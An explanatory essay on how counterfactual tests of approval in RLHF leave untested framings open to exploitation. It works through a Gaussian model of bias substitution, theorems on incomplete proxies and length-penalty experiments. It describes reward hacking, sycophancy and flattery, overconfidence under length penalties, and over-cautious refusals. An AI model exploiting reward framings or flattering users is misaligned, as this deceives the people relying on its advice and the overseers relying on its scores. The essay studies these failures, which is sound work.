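# Counterfactual tests of approval and the framings they leave untested

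## What does it mean to test approval by changing the framing?

Companies that build AI assistants train them partly on approval, which is a judgement that an answer is good, made by people or by a model that predicts their judgements. Approval is useful when there is no answer key, such as when a patient asks which of two treatments to take. But people respond to presentation as well as content. A longer answer, a compliment or a confident tone can win approval even when the advice is no better, and an assistant in training can learn to produce more of the same. One remedy is to test the approval before training on it, by changing the answer's presentation but not its content, asking for a second judgement, and distrusting the approval if it changes. This test covers only the changes in presentation that its designers thought of, so it doesn't show what an assistant might learn from others.

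### Training on approval

The usual procedure goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback. As Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, describe it, people first compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers use these comparisons to fit a reward model, a neural network that takes a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns a score $r(x,y)$. The fit commonly assumes that the chance of a person preferring answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ depends only on the gap between their scores:

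$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

Equal scores give even odds, and a gap of one point gives the higher-scoring answer odds of about 73 to 27.

From then on the reward model judges in place of people. The assistant in training is the policy, a rule $\pi(y \mid x)$ that assigns a probability to every answer it might give. Training changes the policy so as to raise

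$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The expectation is the average score of the policy's answers. The subtracted term is a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, which is the system before this training. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how heavy the penalty is.

In this formula, a point of score counts the same whether it came from accurate advice or a compliment. Wang and colleagues argue that more data cannot fix the problem if the annotators themselves tend to favour flattery, because a larger sample would have the same bias. To study this under controlled conditions, they built a data set in which 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected answers began with "Yes, you are right." A reward model can do fairly well on such data by scoring only the opening phrase.

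### Reasons and framings

Here, a reason is a feature of an answer that bears on whether it deserves approval, such as a correct dose or a mention of a serious side effect. A framing is a feature of how an answer is presented that gives no reason to approve of it. *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) is the classic demonstration that framing affects people's choices. Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 students to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people and to choose between two programmes. One would save 200 people for certain; the other offered a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Of these students, 72% chose the certain option. A second group of 155 read about the same programmes in terms of deaths: either 400 people would die for certain, or there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would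 die. In this group, 22% chose the certain option. Saving 200 of 600 people and losing 400 are the same outcome, so the wording alone lowered that option's share by fifty percentage points. They saw the reversal among physicians too.

Testing approval by changing the framing requires first deciding what counts as framing. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, define a frame as a feature of the situation that can change what people choose but has no bearing on which option they would rather end up with, such as the order of the options or which one is the default. A person who chooses hot chocolate in winter and ice cream in summer shows no framing effect, because the season changes which is worth having. The criterion does not settle every case, because some features both influence the choice as framing and carry information about the options. A confident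 tone may reflect strong evidence, and a default may indicate to a patient what doctors usually advise. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, leave the analyst to judge which dependences are spurious in each problem.

### The screen, step by step

A counterfactual screen starts from a list of framing dimensions, the ways framing can vary. The closest published example, *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025), lists five: length, list formatting, jargon, flattering agreement and vagueness. For each dimension, Bharadwaj and colleagues took 100 questions with answers and had a language model rewrite each answer to exaggerate that feature. For example, the flattering answer to a question about the benefits of exercise opens by praising the user for asking. The original and the rewrite form a counterfactual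 pair, meaning that they differ, as far as possible, only in the exaggerated feature. The researchers then scored both versions and recorded which scored higher.

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) found in *RATE* that a language model told to change only the sentiment of a text also changes other things, such as typing errors and formatting. The difference in score therefore mixes the effect of sentiment with the effect of tidier prose. To correct for this, they turn a negative text positive, turn the result negative again, and compare the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original. Both rewrites have had their typing errors corrected, so the effect of the correction cancels out. This works only if the unwanted changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite and their effect on the score simply adds to the effect of the target feature. A rewriter would break the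 first condition if it dropped a warning whenever it added a compliment but did not restore the warning when it removed the compliment. Bharadwaj and colleagues used the double rewrite for their pairs.

Next comes the comparison with a tolerance. Zero is the wrong choice, because judgements shift a little under any rewording at all. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Matters*, measured the size of that background noise in language models. They gave three small open models decisions to make about moral dilemmas, medical triage, court cases and conflicts of obligation, then presented each case again with the same facts in a different framing. Narration that stressed particular values flipped between 36% and 47% of the decisions, depending on the model. But plain paraphrase, with no framing in it, flipped 18% to 22%. A tolerance that ignores the paraphrase rate would condemn a good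 deal of approval for noise. (These figures concern choices between two options; approval of an answer may be steadier or less steady.)

A judge that gave every answer the same mark would pass these framing tests perfectly, so the screen also needs a second half that changes the content and checks whether approval changes as it should. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this. A language model identifies which qualities matter for the question, such as factual accuracy or relevance, then rewrites the answer to make one of them better or worse while changing as little else as possible. For example, one might replace the correct dose in a medical answer with a wrong one. If approval does not fall, it was not tracking the dose, even if it stayed steady when the tone changed.

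Bharadwaj and colleagues also collected three human judgements on each pair and took the majority verdict. Language models acting as judges chose the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, against roughly 50% for the human majority. The study uses the human verdict as the standard, so a reward model does well if it agrees with people, even where the framing swayed them. A screen for human approval can't use that standard, because the human verdict is what it tests. It has to rely on a prior decision that flattery, or length, is no reason to approve.

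### Counterfactual invariance

Veitch and colleagues give the condition that a screen tries to check. Let $X$ be the input to some predictor $f$, and let $Z$ be a feature that should not matter. Write $X(z)$ for the input that would have occurred had $Z$ taken the value $z$, with all else fixed. The predictor is counterfactually invariant to $Z$ if

$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) \quad \text{for all } z, z'$$

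apart from exceptions of probability zero. Wang and colleagues carry the condition over to reward models by letting the input be a prompt together with an answer: lengthen or shorten the answer, hold the rest constant, and the score stays where it was.

Invariance is always defined relative to a named $Z$, so a score that is invariant to length may still depend on the order of the options. It also requires the score to stay the same across every value of $Z$. A screen tries only one or two rewrites per answer and allows a tolerance, so passing it shows only that the score changed little on the pairs tested. Veitch and colleagues say that invariance cannot be checked directly, because the true counterfactual text is never observed and a language model's rewrite only approximates it. They instead derive a statistical signature that can be tested on ordinary data. Under certain assumptions about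 what causes what in the data, an invariant predictor's scores are independent of $Z$. This independence is necessary for invariance but not sufficient. Wang and colleagues train their reward model to satisfy it. For length, for instance, they sort answers into bins and penalise differences between the bins in the distribution of scores.

### Three uses of a failed test

The simplest way to handle approval that changes with the framing is to discard it. Economists already use a version of this rule. Bernheim and Rangel's *Beyond revealed preference* treats one option as better than another, roughly, only if people never choose the second when the first is available. Goldin and Reck likewise assume that choices reveal preferences when they stay the same across frames, but they note that this assumption fails when people make the same mistake under every frame in which they are observed. Discarding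 also changes whose approval remains. In data on workplace pensions, Goldin and Reck found that employees whose enrolment depended on the default were more likely to prefer being enrolled than those who chose consistently, so the consistent choosers were not representative of all employees. Training only on approval that stays the same across frames could skew an assistant towards the people and questions that framing affects least.

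Subtraction keeps the approval and corrects the score. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, write the standard form as

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - g_i \, \phi_i(x,y)$$

where $\phi_i$ measures the unwanted feature, such as the number of words, and $g_i$ is an estimate of how strongly the score depends on it. The estimate comes from a particular collection of answers, the audit distribution. On that collection the corrected score no longer depends on feature $i$, in the sense of a straight-line fit, and its dependence on every other feature in the analysis is exactly what it was before. The coefficient records an association, though, and may differ from the effect that a careful rewrite would reveal.

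Retraining adds the pairs to the reward model's training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues add pairs in which the exaggerated version is labeled the worse answer. Srivastava and colleagues attach two answers to an unrelated question, so that neither is useful, and label the pair a tie. This teaches the reward model to give no credit for any surface differences that remain between them. Their method doesn't require listing the framings in advance, but only experiments can show how far the training generalizes. Whichever of these methods a developer picks, the result is filtered approval, the signal that remains for the policy to train on.

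### Two treatments and an incomplete list

Suppose a patient asks an assistant about two treatments for the same condition, and the assistant recommends one. The developers test whether approval of its answers changes when they vary length, flattery or expressed confidence. They never vary the order of the treatments or which one the answer presents as the default.

*Structuring healthcare advance directives* reports an experiment on how defaults affect the end-of-life care that Chinese cancer patients choose. When the form had the comfort-oriented option selected in advance, 32.6% chose it, compared with 16.3% when the form had no default. The patients were choosing their own care, not rating advice, so the result makes it plausible that defaults also affect approval but doesn't measure that effect.

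The following invented scores illustrate possible results of testing approval of one answer. The answer recommends A and lists A first. Scores range from 0 to 10, and the tolerance is 0.3.

| Version of the answer | Approval | Change |
|---|---|---|
| As the assistant gave it | 7.0 | |
| Twice as long, nothing added | 7.1 | +0.1 |
| With a compliment to the patient | 7.2 | +0.2 |
| In a more confident tone | 6.9 | −0.1 |
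| With a serious side effect of A left out | 5.4 | −1.6 |
| With B listed first | 6.1, had anyone tried it | −0.9 |

The answer passes the test because approval holds steady across all the tested dimensions and drops when the content gets worse, as a sound judgement should. But 0.9 points of that approval come from A's place in the list, which was not tested. Discarding approvals that fail the test would keep this one, and correcting for length, flattery and confidence would not remove the effect of order.

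Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to stop tracking what it was meant to measure once people optimise for it. Approval was meant to measure good advice, and the screen exists because optimising for approval makes it a worse measure. But filtered approval is also a measure, and the policy now optimises for it, so it may fail in the same way. Lamparth and colleagues raise this worry about reward corrections, arguing that removing a feature from the reward leaves the pressure to exploit the reward in place.

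Two answers to the patient could give the same reasons at the same length, with the same flattery and confidence, and differ only in whether A or B comes first. If filtered approval is higher for the answer that starts with A, will training on filtered approval make the policy give that answer more often, raising its approval without improving its advice? No published experiment seems to have trained a policy on human approval filtered by exactly this screen. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested reward models and model judges, and the economists studied human choices without training a policy.

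If the answer is yes, training alone can explain it. Training makes higher-scoring answers more likely, and it is enough that some of them score higher because of the order of the treatments. The policy does not need to detect the screen, aim to get around it, or have information about which dimensions are on the list.

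## Why can a policy still gain from framings the test never varied?

Suppose developers collect 1,000 approvals for training: 500 were given because of the reasons in the answer, 300 because of framings on the test's list, and 200 because of framings nobody thought to list. A perfect screen removes only the 300. Untested framings then account for 200 of the remaining 700 approvals, so their share rises from 20% to 29%. The test can't detect this, because none of the remaining approvals change when the developers vary the listed framings.

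The screen has cut approvals won by framing of any kind from 500 to 200 and raised the share won by reasons from half to 71%. But there are still five approvals for reasons to every two for untested framing. If the developers go on collecting and screening until they have 1,000 approvals again, about 286 of those will come from untested framing, up from 200 at the start.

A count like this treats the answers as fixed, but a policy in training changes its answers in response to approval, so the next step is to work out how much they change and in which direction.

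### The optimal policy under a KL penalty

The penalty in the training objective, which has weight $\beta$, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL for short. The policy that does best on this objective has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

Here $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a short proof. For any policy $\pi$, the objective works out to

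$$-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The second term does not depend on $\pi$. The divergence in the first term is never negative and is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the unique best policy.

For two answers $a$ and $b$ to the same prompt, $Z(x)$ cancels:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(b)} \; e^{(r(a)-r(b))/\beta}$$

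In the example of the patient choosing between two treatments, listing treatment A first raised approval by 0.9 points, even though the advice was the same in both versions. With $\beta = 0.5$, training multiplies the odds of the A-first version by $e^{1.8}$, or about 6. If the reference policy produced the two versions equally often, the trained policy lists A first 86% of the time.

### A model with a tested and an untested framing

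The odds formula compares one pair of answers. To see what a screen does to a policy's answers overall, describe each answer by three numbers: its quality $q$, a tested framing $f_1$ and an untested framing $f_2$. For the patient, $f_1$ could be length, and $f_2$ could be how strongly the answer presents its recommendation as the default choice. Approval is the plain sum

$$r = q + f_1 + f_2$$

Across the reference policy's answers, the three features are jointly normal, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Quality is uncorrelated with both framings, and the two framings have correlation $\rho$. The penalty weight $\beta$ is 0.5.

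Write $z = (q, f_1, f_2)$ for the features, $w$ for the weights that approval gives them, and $\Sigma$ for their covariance matrix. The reference density is proportional to $e^{-\frac{1}{2} z^\top \Sigma^{-1} z}$, and training multiplies it by $e^{w^\top z/\beta}$. Adding the exponents and completing the square gives

$$-\tfrac{1}{2} z^\top \Sigma^{-1} z + \tfrac{1}{\beta} w^\top z = -\tfrac{1}{2}(z-m)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-m) + \text{constant}, \qquad m = \frac{\Sigma w}{\beta}$$

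So the trained policy's features again follow a normal distribution with the same covariances, but their means have moved from zero to $\Sigma w/\beta$. With these numbers,

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & \rho \\ 0 & \rho & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Before the screen, all three weights are 1, so the means move by $2 \times (1,\; 1+\rho,\; 1+\rho)$. A perfect screen sets the weight on $f_1$ to zero, so the means move by $2 \times (1,\; \rho,\; 1)$.

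| Correlation between the framings | Shift in $(f_1, f_2)$ without the screen | Shift in $(f_1, f_2)$ with the screen | Untested framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 2) | (0, 2) | stays |
| −0.5 | (1, 1) | (−1, 2) | doubles |
| +0.5 | (3, 3) | (1, 2) | shrinks by a third |

At zero correlation, the screen removes the effect of length on approval, as its designers hoped, but leaves the effect of the default unchanged, because the two framings affect approval separately.

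A negative correlation could arise if the reference policy's longer answers survey both treatments evenly, while its short ones present one treatment as the obvious choice. Approval that rewards length then favours even-handed answers, and approval that rewards a strong default favours short ones, so the two partly offset each other and each framing gains only 1. Once the screen removes the reward for length, only the reward for a strong default remains. Answers get shorter than they were before training, and the gain in the untested framing doubles. This is the clearest case of bias substitution, where correcting one bias moves optimisation onto another. Lamparth and colleagues derive the general rule in a model of the same kind, showing that removing a framing that had weight $a$ changes the mean of the other by $-\rho a/\beta$. They also saw expressed confidence rise in a real training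 run when they penalised length.

If long answers also tend to push a default, rewarding either framing increases both, and without a screen each gains 3. Removing the reward for length removes its contribution to the untested framing, pushing a default, whose gain falls back to 2. Length still rises by 1, although approval no longer rewards it, because the policy favours answers that push a default strongly, and those tend to be long.

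A developer who monitors length could therefore draw the wrong conclusion. Length falls in the case where the exploit doubled, which makes the screen look effective, and rises in the case where the exploit shrank, which makes it look broken. The policy passes the screen in all three cases, so a pass doesn't tell the developer whether the exploit grew, shrank or stayed the same.

With the screen in place, the untested framing ends up at 2 whatever the correlation. Features are measured in standard deviations of the reference policy, so the average trained answer pushes its default harder than about 98% of the reference policy's answers. Average filtered approval rises by 4, with 2 from quality and 2 from the untested framing. Anyone who uses filtered approval to measure quality will think the answers improved twice as much as they did.

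In this model, the quality of the advice rises by 2 in every case, with or without the screen, because quality is assumed to be uncorrelated with the framings. That assumption will often be false. Suppose the reference policy's longer answers also tend to be better, with a correlation of 0.5, and no other features are correlated. Quality then rises by 3 without the screen, but only by 2 once the screen removes the reward for length. The screen overcorrects here because length was partly a sign of quality. If the correlation were −0.5, removing the reward for length would instead increase the gain in quality from 1 to 2.

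The table also depends on holding $\beta$ fixed. Lamparth and colleagues point out that removing a feature from the reward changes the spread of the scores, which affects the trained policy because doubling every score has the same effect as halving $\beta$. Developers often rescale scores to a standard spread during training. If they restore the spread that approval had before the screen, the untested framing ends up at about 2.4 for correlation 0, 2 for −0.5 and 2.8 for +0.5. So rescaling increases the exploit from 2 to 2.4 even when the framings are uncorrelated. Quality increases by the same factor, which partly compensates.

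These results are derived algebraically for an ideal policy and a perfect screen. The model assumes that the features of answers are normally distributed and that every extra unit of framing adds the same amount of approval. Real features are not normally distributed, and a tenth compliment probably adds less than the first. The model also treats the screen as a subtraction, whereas discarding whole approvals, as in the count, would change which answers remain and could also change the correlations. No one has fitted the model to human approval before and after a counterfactual screen, so it shows how an exploit could survive but gives no estimate of its size.

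### Proxies that leave something out

An older, more pessimistic argument concerns incomplete objectives. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) ask what happens when a person gives a machine a goal that includes only some of the things the person values. Such a goal is a proxy, or stand-in, for what the person wants.

They describe the state of the world by $L$ attributes, $s = (s_1, \dots, s_L)$. The person's utility $U(s)$ is continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute, so more of anything is better. Resources are limited, so a state is possible only if $C(s) \le 0$, where $C$ is also continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute. Each attribute $i$ also cannot fall below a floor $b_i$. The proxy depends on only $J < L$ attributes and rises with each of them. The machine starts from some initial state and increases the proxy step by step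 until the proxy approaches its highest reachable value.

Their first theorem is that if this process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its floor there. For the proof, suppose an omitted attribute were above its floor. The machine could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise an attribute the proxy includes. That would increase the proxy, so the state was not final.

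Being at the floor may be harmless if the floor is high enough, and the second theorem gives a condition under which it is harmful. Suppose that for every utility level $u$, the set of possible states with utility of at least $u$ is compact, meaning closed and bounded. Then for any $u$, any incomplete proxy and any omitted attribute $k$, there is a number $B$ such that if the floor $b_k$ is below $B$, fully optimising the proxy leaves the person with utility of at most $u$. Since $u$ can be arbitrarily low, the loss has no limit when the floors are low enough. Conversely, if this set is not compact for some $u$, there is a proxy that the machine can fully optimise while still repeatedly returning to states with utility of at least $u$.

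Compactness here means roughly that a large enough change to the world in any direction makes the world either impossible or bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give conditions that guarantee compactness. First, utility and the resource constraint are each a sum of separate terms, one per attribute. Second, raising an attribute always uses at least some minimum amount of the resource. Third, the utility gained per unit of resource spent on an attribute never rises as the attribute grows, and shrinks toward zero.

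Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a platform that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares may add up to at most 100. Suppose each starts at 5 and none can fall below zero. Utility is then 20, the most the constraint allows. If the platform optimises a proxy that counts only revenue and engagement, those two rise to 7.1 each and the other two fall to zero. The proxy rises from 10 to 14.1, while utility falls from 20 to 14.1. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own runs, which start from a different state, utility rises at first and then falls, and every choice of two attributes for the proxy ends in a loss of utility.

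### How far the parallel goes

The second theorem applies to every proxy that omits any attribute, so a proxy that mentions three of four attributes has no more of a guarantee than one that mentions only one. A screen that tests an incomplete list of framings has a similar limitation. In the Gaussian model, each framing added to the list has its weight removed, but the weights on unlisted framings stay the same, however long the list gets.

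Despite the resemblance, filtered approval is not an incomplete proxy in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's sense. Their proxy gives no weight to some of the things that people value, so the machine runs those things down. A screen leaves out things that a policy can exploit, and the policy builds them up because filtered approval still gives them weight, along with quality and much else.

Their theorems also need the attributes to compete for resources. The proof of the first theorem works only because lowering one attribute frees resources to raise another. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show this by changing the model so that the machine must hold every omitted attribute constant. The losses then disappear, and any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in utility. Listing A before B uses no resources, and the answer can still contain every warning it would have contained otherwise. So the theorems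 do not show that exploiting the order makes the advice worse. If the order sways the patient toward the less suitable treatment, it does harm, but not by diverting resources from other attributes.

Other framings compete with content. A compliment takes up room that could have gone to a side effect, and a policy can't learn everything at once. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, make this limit an axiom. In their model, an agent divides a fixed budget of effort among several dimensions of quality, and an evaluation covers only some of them. They prove that the agent never puts more than the ideal amount of effort into a dimension outside the evaluation, and that the total result falls short of the best possible. This theorem is again about neglected quality, but they explain flattery and padding as too much effort spent on something that the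 evaluation measures and overvalues. An untested framing belongs with flattery and padding because it still affects approval, even though the screen doesn't test for it.

One of the results above changes if the effort budget also covers framings. Suppose that quality, the tested framing (length) and the untested framing all earn approval on identical terms, with diminishing returns to effort. The policy then puts a third of its effort into each. If a perfect screen removes the reward for length, the policy splits that third equally between the other two, so each gets half of the total. The untested framing therefore grows even though nothing links it to length in the reference policy's answers. The screen still helps, because quality grows by the same amount.

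Philosophical criticism has led theorists to study proxies that look more like filtered approval. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) report Neth's objection that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider only "subset proxies", which ignore some attributes entirely. Neth proposes studying proxies that respond to every attribute but are simpler than the true value. Cross and colleagues find conditions under which such a proxy can still be catastrophic, meaning that strong enough optimisation drives the true value down to its minimum.

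Their simplest result concerns a world with a finite number of states. A proxy passes the check if it disagrees with people's values on no more than a fraction $\delta$ of the states. If people don't value all states equally and no state is perfect, a catastrophic proxy can pass whenever the check allows even one wrong state, which means whenever $\delta$ is at least one divided by the number of states. When people regard several states as perfect, the check can allow as many errors as there are perfect states, because a proxy becomes catastrophic only if it gets all of those states and at least one bad state wrong.

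Cross and colleagues illustrate this with a railway junction where a machine controls two switches. People value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last causes a collision. If a proxy agrees on the first three settings but gives the collision 1.0, a machine that fully optimises the proxy will crash the trains. With weaker optimisation, the chance of a collision depends on how hard the machine optimises. One optimiser that Cross and colleagues consider has the same form as the KL-penalised policy above. If the four settings start out equally likely, it chooses the collision 37% of the time at $\beta = 0.5$ and more than 99% of the time at $\beta = 0.02$.

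This theorem comes closer to describing a screen than the theorems on omitted attributes do, because its proxy also passes a test and then goes wrong on something the test let through. But it proves only that there is a bad proxy that would pass. Cross and colleagues construct theirs for the purpose, and the theorem doesn't show that training on human approval is likely to produce one. The untested framings in the Gaussian model are a more modest problem with a more ordinary cause, which is that people's judgements respond to them.

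### When the exploit appears

The odds formula also shows what an exploit of this kind requires. First, the untested dimension must affect filtered approval. If two answers differ only in the order of the treatments and get the same approval, then $r(a) - r(b)$ is zero and training does not change their relative odds. An incomplete list is therefore harmless if people are indifferent to whatever is missing from it. Experiments on people can check this requirement more directly than the others, but only for dimensions that someone has thought of.

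The policy must also be able to vary the framing. Training multiplies the reference policy's odds of giving each answer, so an answer with zero probability stays at zero. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) describes the extreme case, where the penalty is removed and the best policy still maximises the reward only over answers that the reference policy could already give. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) discusses this as coverage, which requires the reference policy to put enough probability on high-reward answers. A language model gives at least a tiny probability to almost any wording, so in practice what matters is how much probability an exploit starts with. In the Gaussian model, the corresponding quantity is the variance of $f_2$ in the reference policy's answers, and there is no shift if that variance is zero.

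Finally, optimisation has to be strong enough to find the exploit, and the rarer the framing was to begin with, the stronger it has to be. Suppose the reference policy lists A first in only one answer in 1,000, and that doing so is still worth 0.9 points. At $\beta = 0.5$, the trained policy lists A first in about six answers in 1,000, which few people would notice. At $\beta = 0.1$, it does so in 89% of its answers. A heavier penalty would limit the exploit, but it would also limit the gain in quality.

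These figures are for the ideal policy, and real training only approaches it. The policy learns from the answers it produces, so it cannot learn that a framing increases its reward until it has used that framing. A framing that turns up once in a million answers has about a 1% chance of appearing in the first 10,000. An exploit that would increase reward can therefore go undiscovered in a short training run and emerge in a longer one with the same screen and the same approval.

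## What has happened when policies were trained on corrected or filtered approval?

Nobody seems to have trained a policy on human approval that had passed a counterfactual screen, but four sets of experiments come close. In the first, researchers penalized a policy for length. In the second, they corrected reward models for length and used them to pick the best of 64 answers. In the third, they used a judge model to discard harmful conversations that simulated users had liked. In the fourth, they trained models to answer consistently when the prompt or the sampling method changed. In each set, something improved and something else got worse, though for different reasons. Only the result of the length penalty looks much like an exploit moving from a corrected framing to an uncorrected one.

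### A charge for length

Lamparth and colleagues started from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model that its developer had already tuned to follow instructions. Their approval came from a reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which stayed fixed throughout. For each prompt the policy wrote four answers, and training made the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. This method is called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. Before comparing the answers, the researchers deducted a charge from each score:

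$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda \, \frac{n(y)}{100}$$

Here $n(y)$ is the number of tokens, or word pieces, in the answer. They set $\lambda$ to 0, 4 or 8 and trained four policies at each setting, with different random seeds. At the largest penalty, $\lambda = 8$, an answer of 170 tokens scores 2.7 points higher than an equally good one of 204.

After 600 training steps, the researchers tested the policies on other tasks. Each policy answered 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA and stated how likely each answer was to be right. The researchers used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, to check general ability. To measure sycophancy, they challenged correct answers and counted how often the policy abandoned them.

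| Measure | Before training | No charge | $\lambda = 4$ | $\lambda = 8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of answers (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
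| Correct answers abandoned when challenged | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

The penalty, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the change in the heavily penalized policies. Reward models tend to give confident answers higher scores, so training on one might make any policy overconfident. But runs with no penalty used the same reward model, prompts and number of steps, and their confidence and TriviaQA accuracy barely changed. Without these runs, comparing the heavily penalized policies with the untrained model could not have separated the two possible causes.

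How it did so is less certain. The gap between average confidence and accuracy was 24 percentage points for the unpenalized policies and 43 for the most heavily penalized. Of the 19-point increase, only 4 points came from higher confidence and 15 came from lower accuracy.

Lamparth and colleagues interpret the result as bias substitution. Reward models can give hedged answers lower scores even when they are correct, and a length penalty also counts against the extra words, so dropping hedges can raise the reward in two ways. But a policy that has to be brief might drop its hedges whether or not the reward model favors confidence, and neither explanation obviously accounts for why it would get more trivia wrong. The researchers didn't test whether confidence increased the reward for policies trained with the length penalty, although they suggest a regression that would. Training on the length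 penalty alone, with no reward model, would also show the effect of shortening by itself.

The evidence comes from one policy model, one reward model and one set of prompts, and a single judge model graded all the trivia answers. At the middle penalty, the changes in confidence and accuracy were mostly within the margin of error. At the heaviest penalty, the 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy is wide, from 0.29 to 0.52, but still below the interval for the policies trained without a penalty. Stating a probability after a trivia answer also differs from using a confident tone in medical advice.

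The length penalty also differs from a counterfactual screen because the researchers chose $\lambda$ instead of estimating it. They may have set it high enough to punish length, not just remove the reward for it. The policies trained with the largest penalties did write shorter answers than the untrained model. That doesn't prove the penalty was too large, because in the Gaussian model of two correlated framings, even a perfect correction could make answers shorter than they were before training.

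Policies trained with a length penalty showed no reliable change in how often they abandoned correct answers, although there was some reason to expect sycophancy to rise as well. Lamparth and colleagues had examined 14,375 answers by eight models to people describing personal conflicts in which other readers thought them at fault. Answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, so a length penalty could favour them. However, siding with someone in a quarrel differs from giving way on a fact, and the untrained model already abandoned 65% of its correct answers, which may have left little room for an increase.

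The reward model had other biases that a policy could have exploited. In 2026, Wang and co-authors audited it by rewriting answers without changing their length. Of the 17 features they tested, the reward model favoured 10 that a stronger judge model marked down, including triple spaces between words and invented supporting details. Lamparth and colleagues cite this audit but did not look for those features in their trained policies. They also cite Miao and co-authors, who used the same kind of length penalty on three larger models with a different reward model. A GPT-4 judge still rated those penalised policies worse late in training, and the remaining problem was over-cautious refusals. Miao's team gave examples of these refusals but did not compare how often they occurred with and without the penalty.

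### Length corrections and the best of 64 answers

Lamparth and colleagues also re-tested two published length corrections without training a policy. An even smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, wrote 64 answers to each prompt, and a reward model selected the highest-scoring one with and without each correction. Like training, this selection favors answers the reward model scores highly, but it can't change how Llama writes. The prompts were open-ended requests from AlpacaEval and school mathematics problems from GSM8K.

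One correction, which Huang and co-authors published in 2025, fits a smooth curve of score against length across a whole collection of answers and subtracts it from the scores. Across all the AlpacaEval answers, it reduced the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But picking the best answer only involves comparing answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, the average size of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116, and for three of the five reward models it switched from favouring longer answers to favouring shorter ones.

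Suppose, for example, that a reward model scores recipes at about 8 points and one-line facts at about 4, and that recipes are typically 300 words long and facts 20. Across both kinds of prompt, scores rise by about 1.4 points per 100 words. If length doesn't affect scores among recipes, subtracting 1.4 points per 100 words from every score creates a bias against longer recipes. A 350-word recipe then scores 1.4 points less than an equally good 250-word one.

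The other correction, by Fein and co-authors (2026), uses long and short answers to the same prompt to estimate a direction in the reward model's internal activations, then removes that direction. On AlpacaEval, it brought the within-prompt correlation closer to zero for all five reward models. In the table, a win rate above 50% means a judge preferred the answers picked with the correction more often than not, after an adjustment for length.

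| Reward model | AlpacaEval win rate, Huang | AlpacaEval win rate, Fein | GSM8K accuracy, uncorrected | GSM8K accuracy, Huang | GSM8K accuracy, Fein |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (the oldest) | 50.4% | 54.4% | 32.8% | 32.3% | 36.4% |
| Allen Llama 8B | 48.7% | 46.2% | 71.5% | 67.9% | 71.3% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 50.1% | 51.5% | 68.3% | 68.3% | 68.5% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 48.2% | 51.7% | 71.9% | 71.3% | 71.9% |
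| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 51.2% | 51.8% | 65.8% | 66.2% | 65.7% |

Fein's correction improved the AlpacaEval picks for four of the five reward models, and with the oldest it also raised mathematics accuracy by 3.6 points. Huang's correction improved them for two, worsened them for two and made no clear difference for the fifth. Most of these effects are small, and the adjustment for length is imperfect. In an earlier study that Lamparth and colleagues cite, one model's length-adjusted win rate ranged from 23% to 29% depending on whether it was told to write longer or shorter answers.

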